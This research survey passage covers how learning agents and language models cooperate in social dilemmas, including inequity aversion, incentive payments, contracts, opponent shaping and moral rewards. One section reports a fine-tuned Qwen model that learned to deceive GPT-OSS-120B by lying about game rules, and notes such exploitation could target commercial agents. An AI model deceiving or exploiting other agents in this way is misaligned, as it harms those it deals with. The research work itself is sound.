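Hughes and colleagues published the best-known test of built-in goals in these games in 2018. They trained groups of five agents, some of which had an aversion to earning more than others (guilt) or less than others (envy). Groups of purely selfish agents did badly in both games. Guilt and envy each helped in one game and did little or nothing in the other:

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
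|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement, but most of the group must have it | Small improvement, even if all five agents have it |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even if only one agent in five has it |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent that has collected more apples than the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning the river, because cleaning produces apples for them. In groups of five guilty agents, two did large amounts of cleaning. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine the others, but fining them for picking apples does not teach them to clean the river.

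Fines work better in Harvest, where agents only have to stop picking too many apples. An envious agent immediately fines those that pick too many, and the fined agents learn to pick fewer. Guilt is a less reliable signal there because whether picking an apple does harm depends on how many other apples are nearby, and that number changes quickly.

Envy protected the apples through fines, each of which destroyed as much reward as 51 apples provide. Hughes and colleagues found that groups lost huge amounts of reward this way. Guilt avoided that loss, but because guilty agents were easy to exploit, most of the group had to feel guilt for it to work.

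The experiments also supported the idea that these penalties act as an early warning. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared.

The best results came with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of only 0.05. In the prisoner's dilemma, guilt needs a weight above 1/3 to make an agent cooperate with a cooperator. A smaller weight works in the grid worlds because agents there compare running totals at every step, so they are penalized many times for the same lead. Suppose a running total fades by 5% per step. An agent one apple ahead of everyone else then loses about 0.05 × 20 = 1 in reward before its lead disappears, which cancels the value of the apple. A designer therefore cannot reuse a weight from a one-shot game in a longer one.

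In a simpler experiment, Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms and gave one a button. Guilty agents often pressed a button that sent their own uncollected apples to the other room, which a selfish agent would never do. Envious agents pressed a button that removed the apples of a partner that had started with twice as many, although they gained nothing by it. Envy can therefore destroy wealth in one game even though it can protect a shared stock in another.

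### Equality without cooperation

Inequity aversion cannot help agents that are equally selfish and do equally badly. Wei and colleagues found such a case when they trained pairs of agents in Harvest. Selfish agents scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, but they had stripped the map almost bare by the end of the episode. Inequity-averse agents did no better, earning a combined 0.43 per step compared with 0.49 for the selfish pair.

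Agents trained with Wei and colleagues' own formula, which combines concern for the partner's reward with a preference for equality, earned 0.72. The study included only one training run per method in Harvest, so chance may account for some of the difference.

Their evidence from Cleanup is stronger, with ten runs for each method. They made the game harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time, and counted an agent as a cleaner if it used the beam at least 50 times per episode.

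| Agents' goal | Runs in which both cleaned | Combined reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Sum of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

Agents that maximised the sum of both rewards earned a much lower sum than agents with a different goal. In principle, they could have matched the best pair by copying its behaviour, so the low sum came from what they learned. In every run, one agent did all the cleaning and the other collected apples. They cleaned almost as often as the best pair but got about 38% less reward for each use of the beam.

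The more successful agents put a weight of 0.7 on their partner's reward and 0.3 on their own. Wei and colleagues searched for good settings and chose a stronger preference for equality in Cleanup than in Harvest. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with the Cleanup settings would cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. An agent with the Harvest settings would cooperate with both, because it values being exploited at about 1.66 and mutual defection at 1. The agents always trained with partners that had the same settings, so the experiments do not show how they would fare against a selfish partner.

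Equality is an even worse guide when agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues tested this in a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 1.5 per apple and the other five earned 0.5. Agents could remove each other from the game for 25 steps instead of fining each other.

With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners stopped moving. They fell so far behind that the envy penalty outweighed everything else, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Agents with a target angle of equal rewards did better overall, but the low earners targeted the high earners. Both types fired equally often, yet the high earners spent more time out of the game. The low earners had learned to do this because removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards, which their goal encouraged.

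Demir and colleagues corrected this by comparing each agent with its own best and worst results so far. Low earners then took part in the harvest, and the targeted attacks stopped. The method also helped in Coins, a game in which two agents each have a colour and can pick up coins of either colour. When one agent takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses more than the taker gains. Selfish agents picked up every coin and averaged a reward of about zero. With the corrected form of inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour.

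The corrected agents observed only nearby agents' rewards and passed on what they knew about the rest, yet they did about as well as agents with full information. They reported honestly because they had no way to lie, but in a market, an agent might claim to be doing badly so that others would hold back.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure the right amount of guilt in people instead of searching for it. They used data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and rated their happiness. They estimated how much worse the volunteers felt about a partner's bad result when they had made the choice themselves, and used the estimate, 1.118, as the weight on guilt in a similar game for two learning agents.

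The guilty agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%, while selfish agents chose it only 10.1% of the time. But the guilty agents also had the lowest combined return of the four groups, 18.4 compared with 22.7 for the selfish agents. Guilt made the agents more cautious, which lowers returns when the lottery pays more on average. Some of the gap may also be the guilt penalty itself, if the returns include it.

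The close match with people is weak evidence that the method works. The standard error of the estimated weight was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with no guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained each group only once. Agents with a weight of 1 chose the safe option 39.8% of the time, so stronger guilt seems to produce more caution, and some weight would have matched the human rate regardless of what the happiness data showed.

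### Agents that learn to pay each other

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate by paying each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains why agents rarely learn when to pay if payment is treated as just another action. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, which can take many episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, so it counts the reward the payer gives up but not the later benefit.

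In their method, each agent learns a payment rule separately from its other behaviour. The agents play an episode, and the recipients update their policies using their own rewards plus the payments. All the agents then play again. Each payer calculates how a small change in its payments would have changed what the recipients learned, and how that would have affected its own reward in the second episode. It adjusts its payment rule accordingly, taking the cost of the payments into account.

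To do this calculation, a payer has to know how the recipients learn. Yang and colleagues first gave the agents direct access to each other's policies. In another version, the agents estimated those policies from observed behaviour, which was slower but still worked in a simple game. Even then, a payer had to know what the others saw and what rewards they received.

In Escape Room, the simple game, one agent can earn 10 points by leaving through a door, but only if the other pulls a lever and loses 1 point. Selfish agents either stayed where they were or both went to the door, and neither escaped. When agents could learn to give each other points, one pulled the lever while the other left, and their combined score came close to the maximum of 9.

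They also did well in a small version of Cleanup with two agents. One cleaned the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected almost as many apples as a pair trained centrally to maximise their joint reward, and far more than selfish or inequity-averse pairs.

The agent that gave rewards learned for itself which actions to reward. Yang and colleagues tested it with scripted partners and found that, for much of training, it gave more reward for successful cleaning than for firing the beam and missing. Later it began to reward misses as well, probably because the partner it trained with no longer missed, so it no longer needed to distinguish the two.

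Payments did not always lead to mutual cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents that could pay each other both learned to cooperate. But when only one could pay, it paid its partner to cooperate while defecting itself. Jackson and Wilkie's theory of side payments describes this incentive.

Agents that can stop payments at any time can also exploit the agents they pay. The master's thesis *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reduced the reward for leaving the Escape Room from 10 to 1.1. Selfish agents in this version learned to stay where they were and got 0. With Yang and colleagues' method, one agent paid the other to pull the lever, then stopped paying once the habit had formed. The other agent kept pulling the lever at a loss and would have been better off never accepting a payment.

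Chelărescu then let agents reject payments. This ended the exploitation but also the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying where they were. The sender still bore the cost of a rejected payment, which made it harder to find a payment that worked for both.

In Cleanup, the payer lost out. The cleaner ended with a return of about 100 and the apple picker with −60, while independent selfish agents got about 5 each. The pair's total was 40 instead of 10, but the picker had paid far too much. When it tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped working.

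A binding contract would address both failures. The payer in Escape Room could not stop paying halfway through, and the picker in Cleanup could refuse a deal it expected to leave it worse off. But the agents would need to learn to predict what a contract will be worth to them, which is hard.

### Learning to use contracts

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* tests experimentally whether learning agents can find the cooperative outcomes that the theory predicts. The simplest approach is to have the agents learn at the same time which contracts to propose, which to accept and how to play afterwards. This fails in complex games because a contract's value depends on how the agents play under it, and at first they play badly.

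The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two untrained agents cooperate or defect at random. Without a contract, each gets 1.5 on average. A contract that fines defectors 1.5 doesn't change that average, because the fines each agent pays and receives cancel out. If the responder must also pay a fee of 1, it gets only 0.5 on average and learns to reject the contract. Once it rejects every contract, the agents never play under one, so they never learn to cooperate under one. In a grid world, agents may need millions of steps to learn to play well, so they have plenty of time to start rejecting good contracts.

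MOCA, short for Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, separates learning to play under contracts from learning to negotiate them. In the first phase, agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to behave under each. In the second, they learn to propose and accept contracts.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that have finished the first phase cooperate under the fine and defect without it. The responder then gets a payoff of 2 if it accepts the contract and 1 if it vetoes it, so it has a clear reason to accept. Haupt and colleagues took the idea from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act well under many goals. Here each contract in effect gives the agents a different goal.

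The researchers tested MOCA in five games: two single-move games, including a public goods game, and three longer ones that simulated pollution (Cleanup), a shared resource (Harvest) and traffic. They trained groups of two, four and eight agents, five times each. For comparison, they also trained purely selfish agents, agents that could give gifts, and agents that learned jointly to maximise the group's total reward.

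Contracts generally raised welfare above what selfish agents and gift-givers achieved. This fits the theory, since contract payments, unlike gifts, are conditional. The results also show that agents that learn by trial and error, rather than by calculating an equilibrium, can benefit from contracts if their training first gives them enough experience of them.

The exceptions were Harvest with two agents and the public goods game, where contracts had no clear advantage. Two agents put less pressure on the apples than eight, so there may have been less for a contract to fix. But Wei and colleagues found a large gap between selfish and cooperative pairs in their version of Harvest, so the small number of agents cannot be the whole explanation. The public goods result is more surprising, because a single-move game should be the easiest place to learn about contracts. The theorem guarantees the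 best outcome only in equilibrium, which a learning algorithm may not reach.

The amount of training the agents needed is also unclear, because the paper gives 10 million steps for the grid worlds in its main text but 5 million in a figure caption.

### Searching for a good contract

MOCA's agents choose their own contracts. Someone who runs a system might prefer to choose a contract for them, but testing each contract means training a group of agents from scratch to see how they respond. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to find a good contract with few such tests.

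Their version of Cleanup starts with five agents that collect apples. A principal can recruit up to five more to clean the river and pay them by taxing the collectors' rewards. The contract must leave each collector at least as well off as before and give each cleaner at least 0. After testing some contracts, the method builds a statistical model that predicts how untested ones would perform and whether everyone would accept them. It uses these predictions to choose which contracts to test next.

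The search tested only 20 contracts in each of five runs. The best contract had five cleaners and a 4% tax. A collector's return rose from 30.27 without recruitment to 49.96 after the tax.

The cleaners got a return of 0.28, barely above the minimum they would accept. In the theory of formal contracts, responders also end up close to their minimum. The minimum return that a designer sets for the workers can therefore matter more to them than the search method.

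The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the contract. The best arrangement had ten agents and the baseline had five, so the collectors benefited from extra labour as well as from the tax that paid for it. A fairer test would run ten agents both with and without the tax.

### What the designers supplied

In the MOCA experiments, people decided in advance what the contracts could cover. The Cleanup contract pays an agent for removing waste, and the Harvest contract charges an agent for picking apples where few are left. The agents chose only the size of the payment. Molina Concha and colleagues likewise decided in advance that collectors would pay cleaners, and searched only for the tax rate and the number of cleaners.

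This makes learning much easier, but it skips a hard part of writing a contract, working out which behaviour causes the problem. The designers of Harvest can define overpicking precisely because they know exactly how apples grow, whereas the operators of a real market may not know which actions are harmful until after the harm occurs. Inequity aversion requires less of this knowledge, since the agents only need to compare rewards. Yang and colleagues' payers went further, learning from experience which actions to reward.

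The games also leave little room for cheating on a contract. An agent in Cleanup cannot put waste into the river, so it cannot create a mess to be rewarded for removing it. A company that rewarded its software agents for every error they fixed would have to worry about agents introducing errors in order to fix them.

The agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge and learned to play a single game. Mehta and Shah's had two layers of 64 units. Such agents cannot read a contract, argue about what it means or recognise a situation from another context. They also usually trained with the same partners they were tested with. A language model brings habits learned from human text and may meet new partners, so methods may work better or worse with it than they did in grid worlds.

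Finally, the researchers could change any agent's reward at will. A fine in Harvest takes 50 from an agent's reward even if the agent has collected fewer than 50 apples. Chelărescu's apple picker finished with a return of −60, so it gave away more reward than it earned. A real buyer would have run out of money before then, and the cleaner would have gone unpaid.

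## Fine-tuning language models to cooperate

A language model's habits come from human text and from its developer, which has trained it to be helpful. Developers can change those habits by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a particular task.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether cooperative habits last when a model learns to pursue its own reward alongside another agent. The habits disappeared in every model and game they tried. They then fine-tuned a model with a rule that takes the other agent's learning into account, and most runs produced agents that cooperate with each other but retaliate against greedy partners.

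### Three games in text

Piche and colleagues used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each agent scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Language models' training data includes a lot of text about this game, so the prompts omit its name and label the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, the agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 to an agent, and both agents can see all the values. They claim items at the same time, without talking. If they claim more items than there are, they share the items in proportion to their claims.

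Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. The agents divide ten coins. Each holds a different hand from rock, paper and scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. Neither can see the other's hand, so each sends one message before claiming coins. Both hands and claims become visible at the end of the round, which exposes any lie.

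If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, it earns 0 and its partner earns 100. If both claim all ten coins, they get five each, which earns the agent with the losing hand 5 and its partner 50. Claiming the coins therefore raises that agent's reward by 5 and lowers its partner's by 50. Each agent holds the winning hand half the time on average, so two cooperators average 50 each per round, while two greedy agents average 27.5. An agent that gave its partner's reward a weight above 1/10 would claim nothing with the losing hand, but a selfish agent will do so only if it expects its partner to return the favour.

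### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues first used naive multi-agent training on small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. In this method, a model plays many games against itself. The algorithm compares each result with the average of similar games and makes the moves from games with above-average results more likely.

Every model ended up at the greedy level of reward in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' rewards started above that level and gradually fell to it. In Split No-Comm, agents learned to claim as much as possible of every item, including those they hardly valued. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

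The models became greedy without being told to. A company that fine-tunes its agent to earn more in a market with many other learning agents could accidentally remove the agent's cooperative behavior.

The simplest remedy is to train each agent on the sum of both agents' rewards. Agents trained this way averaged 49.9 in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents, however, they earned only 17.5 while the greedy agents earned 50.6, which fits the theoretical prediction that unconditional cooperators will be exploited. A cooperator that claimed all ten coins whenever it had the winning hand would average 25 against a greedy agent, so these agents must sometimes have claimed too little.

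### Shaping another learner

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its behaviour partly to influence what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to this field with LOLA, a method developed for small networks.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ their expected total rewards. A naive agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead and raises

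V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the step the partner is about to take to increase its own reward, and η is the size of that step. The first agent can influence the direction of the step through its own behavior.

Suppose an agent in the running example cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 now and raises it by 2(p − q) on average in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, the value Foerster and colleagues used, a naive partner will learn to cooperate if p − q is above about 0.52. A naive agent ignores how p and q affect what its partner learns. If its partner's play is fixed, each act of cooperation lowers its own payoff by 1, so the agent reduces both p and q. A LOLA agent takes the effect on its partner's learning into account, so it has a reason to keep p high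 and q low, which is close to tit for tat.

Foerster and colleagues used the payoffs of the running example with 3 subtracted from each. Converted to the scale used here, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94, close to the 2 they would get by always cooperating. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 1.72 and the naive learner 1.46, both much more than agents earned in pairs of naive learners.

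LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters, but Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated those parameters from behaviour. In a version of the Coins game, LOLA agents with full access picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for agents that had to estimate and 50% expected from picking at random.

The method also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is wrong when the partner uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, and Piche and colleagues considered the method impractical for language models.

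*LOQA* (2024) assumes that the partner is more likely to choose actions from which it expects more reward, and calculates how the agent's own behaviour changes those expectations. This avoids simulating the partner's next learning step.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the approach further, to a single extra term in the ordinary learning rule. An action's advantage is how much more total reward it brings than the agent would expect on average in that situation. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage A₁(t) is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁(t) with

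A₁(t) + βγ · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …] · A₂(t)

The first term is the agent's own advantage from its current move. A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at the same moment, so it measures whether that move is good for the partner. The sum in brackets combines the agent's own past advantages, giving recent ones more weight, and measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent. The constant β sets the strength of the extra term, and when β is 0 the rule is the same as ordinary training.

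The extra term encourages moves that help the partner if the interaction has gone well, and moves that hurt the partner if it has gone badly. Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 2 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. After one earlier round with an advantage of 1, the total is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.62, so cooperation becomes more likely. If the earlier advantage was −1, the total is −2.62 and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent learns to reciprocate even though its reward doesn't include its partner's reward.

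Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA and LOQA depend on similar products of the two agents' advantages. They also proved that the extra term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so agents that have reached one stay there. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the rule cannot move agents from it to cooperation.

Their small networks learned something close to tit for tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also did well in a seven-agent harvesting game, where five copies of the trained agent shared the apples with two greedy agents. The best of ten runs scored 1.63, on a scale where a random agent scores 0, and no other method scored above 0.94. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula with an extra term for each other agent.

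### What the trained language models did

Piche and colleagues made two main changes to apply the rule to a language model. They ran several games from the same random starting conditions and compared each result with the average of the others, because separate networks that estimate advantages tend to be unreliable for such models. They also had the model play half its games against earlier versions of itself. Without the earlier versions, agents stayed greedy in Split No-Comm, and without the grouped games, they barely learned in Trust-and-Split. With β at 0, every run turned greedy, so neither change was enough by itself.

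They trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game. The table gives average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
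| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Among agents trained on summed reward, an agent that turns greedy earns slightly more than before, 50.6 instead of 49.9. Among Advantage Alignment agents, its reward falls from 41.6 to 30.0, so users would have no reason to switch to a greedy agent. Against greedy partners, Advantage Alignment agents earn only 1.3 less than greedy agents do, so they lose little by reciprocating even when few others do.

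Protection lowers reward when everyone is cooperative, since the Advantage Alignment pairs earned 8.3 less than the pairs trained on summed reward. Advantage Alignment agents also exploited partners that always cooperated, earning 44.9 while those partners earned 37.1. An agent that still maximises its own reward has no incentive to avoid exploiting a partner that never retaliates.

The results in Split No-Comm were similar. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for pairs of greedy agents. When paired with a greedy agent, they earned 82.0 and the greedy agent earned 86.5. An unconditional cooperator earned 68.3 against a greedy agent, which earned 141.7.

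### Partners trained to exploit

The greedy agents in these matches had not trained against their opponents, so Piche and colleagues ran a harder test. They froze one agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it.

The first frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to a low level of reasoning. The new agent was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. After about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model began to exploit the larger model, sometimes by lying about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore claim fewer coins. The larger model accepted this, and in a published conversation it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering that its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, ended the same way.

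When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate because the partner retaliated against greed, which made cooperation more rewarding. This is stronger evidence of robustness than the matches against ready-made greedy agents, but it covers only the strategies that this learner could find. A fine in an enforced contract limits what any defector can gain, whereas Piche and colleagues offer no worst-case guarantee for their agents.

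The test also provides little evidence of how a current frontier model would perform at full effort. But it shows that a partner can exploit a model without being more capable, if the partner can practise against a fixed copy. Anyone with access to a commercial agent could try this.

### Where the training failed

Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended up greedy. If those two earned the usual 27.5, the other six must have averaged about 46, so the overall average of 41.6 doesn't describe a typical run. Piche and colleagues traced the failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to generate text and those used in training. The affected models drifted from normal language and stopped following the required format. A developer could discard a failed run before releasing an agent, but would first have to test for the failure.

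Results were worse with another model family. Piche and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down after roughly 400 steps and produced malformed text. Settings tuned for Olmo might fix this.

The strength of the extra term, β, must also be chosen carefully. If β is too small, agents become greedy. If it is too large, agents can increase the term by making their own past advantages negative and then hurting their partner, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues used a different β in each game, from 0.5 to 2.

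All three games have only two players. The seven-agent harvest suggests that the rule can work in larger groups, but those agents were small networks that could not talk. In a group, retaliation may also hurt bystanders, such as other agents that share the apples.

Finally, training requires the other agent's advantages, which depend on its rewards. A developer has these when training a model against its own copies, and the agent does not need them after training. Rival companies are unlikely to share this information, so each would have to train its agent privately and hope that its cooperative behavior carries over to unfamiliar agents.

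Opponent shaping can also serve selfish ends. Piche and colleagues cite work by Segura, Hailes and Musolesi in which language models steered opponents into exploitable positions. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a method for shaping an opponent's beliefs, in which the reward determines whether it leads towards cooperation, concealment or confusion. Work such as *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) continues the search for new rules.

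### Reciprocity from varied partners

Agents may not need a special learning rule to cooperate if they meet enough kinds of partner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small sequence models, which predict the next item in a series much as a language model does, to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen habits, and was not told which kind of partner it had. The agents learned to cooperate with each other through ordinary reinforcement learning.

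Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation barely worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain. To test this, they first trained agents only against the random programs. These agents learned to work out a partner's habits during a game and adapt to them. Because they adapted, a new agent could learn to extort them by rewarding them just enough to keep them cooperating. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

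Training with varied partners was not enough to make the agents cooperate. Agents that received a description of their partner at the start no longer had to work out its habits, and they ended up defecting. Agents that trained only against another learner also defected.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Piche and colleagues that ordinary training made a model greedy even when its partners included earlier versions of itself. But the two pools of partners were very different. Earlier versions of one model may all become greedy together, while random programs include some that reward cooperation and some that punish defection. The games and models also differed. A direct test would train a language model against a varied pool without the extra term. Weis and colleagues think the approach could scale because developers already train language models on many tasks and behaviours, but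 their evidence comes from one simple game.

### Moral rewards

Designers can also reward cooperative behaviour directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral philosophy. Their utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. Their deontological reward, based on duty rather than results, penalises the agent for defecting against a partner that has just cooperated. The researchers found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple games.

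The utilitarian reward is the same as the summed reward in Trust-and-Split, so it leaves the agent open to the same exploitation. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation while making models easier for selfish agents to exploit. Adding a deontological penalty to the agent's own payoff avoids this problem. In the running example, defecting gains the agent 1, so a penalty above 1 makes it cooperate after its partner has cooperated. The penalty doesn't apply to defecting against a defector, so the agent retaliates.

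Such a penalty needs only a record of the partner's last move, whereas Advantage Alignment needs the partner's advantages. But the designer has to define defection, which is easy in a game with two moves and harder in Trust-and-Split, where the designer would have to decide whether claiming three coins with a losing hand counts as defection.

Another option is to show a model the right answers instead of rewarding its attempts. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes how researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish agent and for a moral one, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to copy them in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first. The moral agent follows an economic model called *homo moralis*, which in its standard form gives a weight κ to the payoff the agent would get if everybody acted as it does:

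U = (1 − κ) · own payoff + κ · payoff if both make the same choice

In the running example, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 to the agent and defecting is worth 3 − 2κ. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1. The agent therefore cooperates in both cases if κ is above 1/2, so a defector can again exploit it.

It is unclear how far the moral lessons a model learns from a game extend. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues tested their model on games too similar to the training game to show that it had learned a general principle. A model that cooperates in several two-by-two games may not have learned to cooperate when sharing a server or negotiating a price.

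### Instructions and team training

Writing a prompt takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning, and a principal can change the prompt for each task. Piche and colleagues tried prompts that told a model they had not fine-tuned to play tit for tat, and that defined cooperation and defection for each game. The prompts worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only had to copy a letter. They did not produce reliable cooperation in Split No-Comm or Trust-and-Split, where the model had to compare values, judge its partner's last claim and then choose its own. Stronger models might follow such instructions better.

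Li and Shirado (2025) note in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models can suggest cooperative choices when a prompt spells out prosocial preferences or conditions, but that people rarely know those conditions in advance. A prompt that only asks for generosity also leaves the model vulnerable to free riders.

AI developers have a commercial reason to train for a different kind of cooperation, in which copies of one model work as a team. *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's research system, which divides a question among several copies of Claude, beat a single copy by 90.2% on the company's internal test. The system's designers wrote the copies' roles into prompts by hand. Epoch AI expected developers to replace such fixed roles with training in which models learn to divide work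 and avoid interfering with each other.

Team training can improve skills such as sharing information and avoiding conflicting edits. But the copies serve one user, as the nodes of the contract net did, so they face no social dilemma. If they all receive the same reward, their training resembles the summed-reward training in Trust-and-Split, which produced agents that worked very well with each other but were easily exploited by greedy agents. Epoch AI was much less certain about what would happen between agents from different laboratories with competing interests.

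### Models that reason before they answer

Developers also train models to work through a problem before answering. In 2025, two groups found that this kind of reasoning can reduce cooperation. Li and Shirado gave models several economic games, including a prisoner's dilemma with the running example's payoffs multiplied by 100. In their public goods game, each of four players had 100 points to keep or contribute, and contributions were doubled. The table shows how often models cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

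| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, then 16 | 96, then 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96, then 3 | 100, then 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3, then 0 | 23, then 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its extended thinking mode | 100, then 96 | 99, then 93 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise concluded, in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games.

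Some of these pairs differ in more than reasoning. For example, o1 and GPT-4o are separate models, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone. When it wrote out 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. In one trial, however, the steps GPT-4o generated for itself ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the drop may be due as much to how the model framed the problem as to the length of its reasoning.

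Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without reasoning, is the clearest exception. It kept almost all of its cooperation when reasoning was switched on. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. A model's earlier training seems to affect cooperation at least as much as whether it reasons.

Defecting in a single round is also the correct choice for a player that cares only about its own points. The results are more worrying when the game is repeated, because permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation among selfish players in the public goods game if the chance of another round is at least 1/3. Li and Shirado had groups of four play ten rounds without telling them how many there would be. Groups of o1 cooperated only about 20% of the time throughout and earned an average of 740 points, while groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932.

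In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding. Over the rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less and o1 cooperated more, so the gap narrowed. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation started at 57.5% and fell below 50%. A user would have done better choosing o1 in any mixed group, although groups with more o1 agents earned less overall.

Li and Shirado suggest that the cause may be that some reasoning techniques came from programs built to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their experiments do not distinguish this possibility from a simpler explanation, that a model working through the payoffs finds that defecting gives a higher payoff in the current round and reasons no further.

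## Tests of contracts and mediators on existing language models

A platform operator cannot fine-tune the agents that many developers bring to the platform, but can change the rules under which those agents interact. Rules are easier to test on language models than on small trained agents, because a researcher can describe a contract or a mediator in the prompt.

### Contracts in Minecraft

In an early test, *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023) adapted Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by prompting a language model to choose its actions. Two of these agents negotiated a contract in ordinary English before they played, and a judge then assessed their conduct against it.

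In one game, the agents mined a mound of iron and diamonds, and each kind of ore was worth more to one agent than to the other. Without a contract, each agent took whatever served it best, and some ore went to the agent that valued it less. Both published contracts assigned each kind of ore to the agent that valued it more, which produced the highest possible total value.

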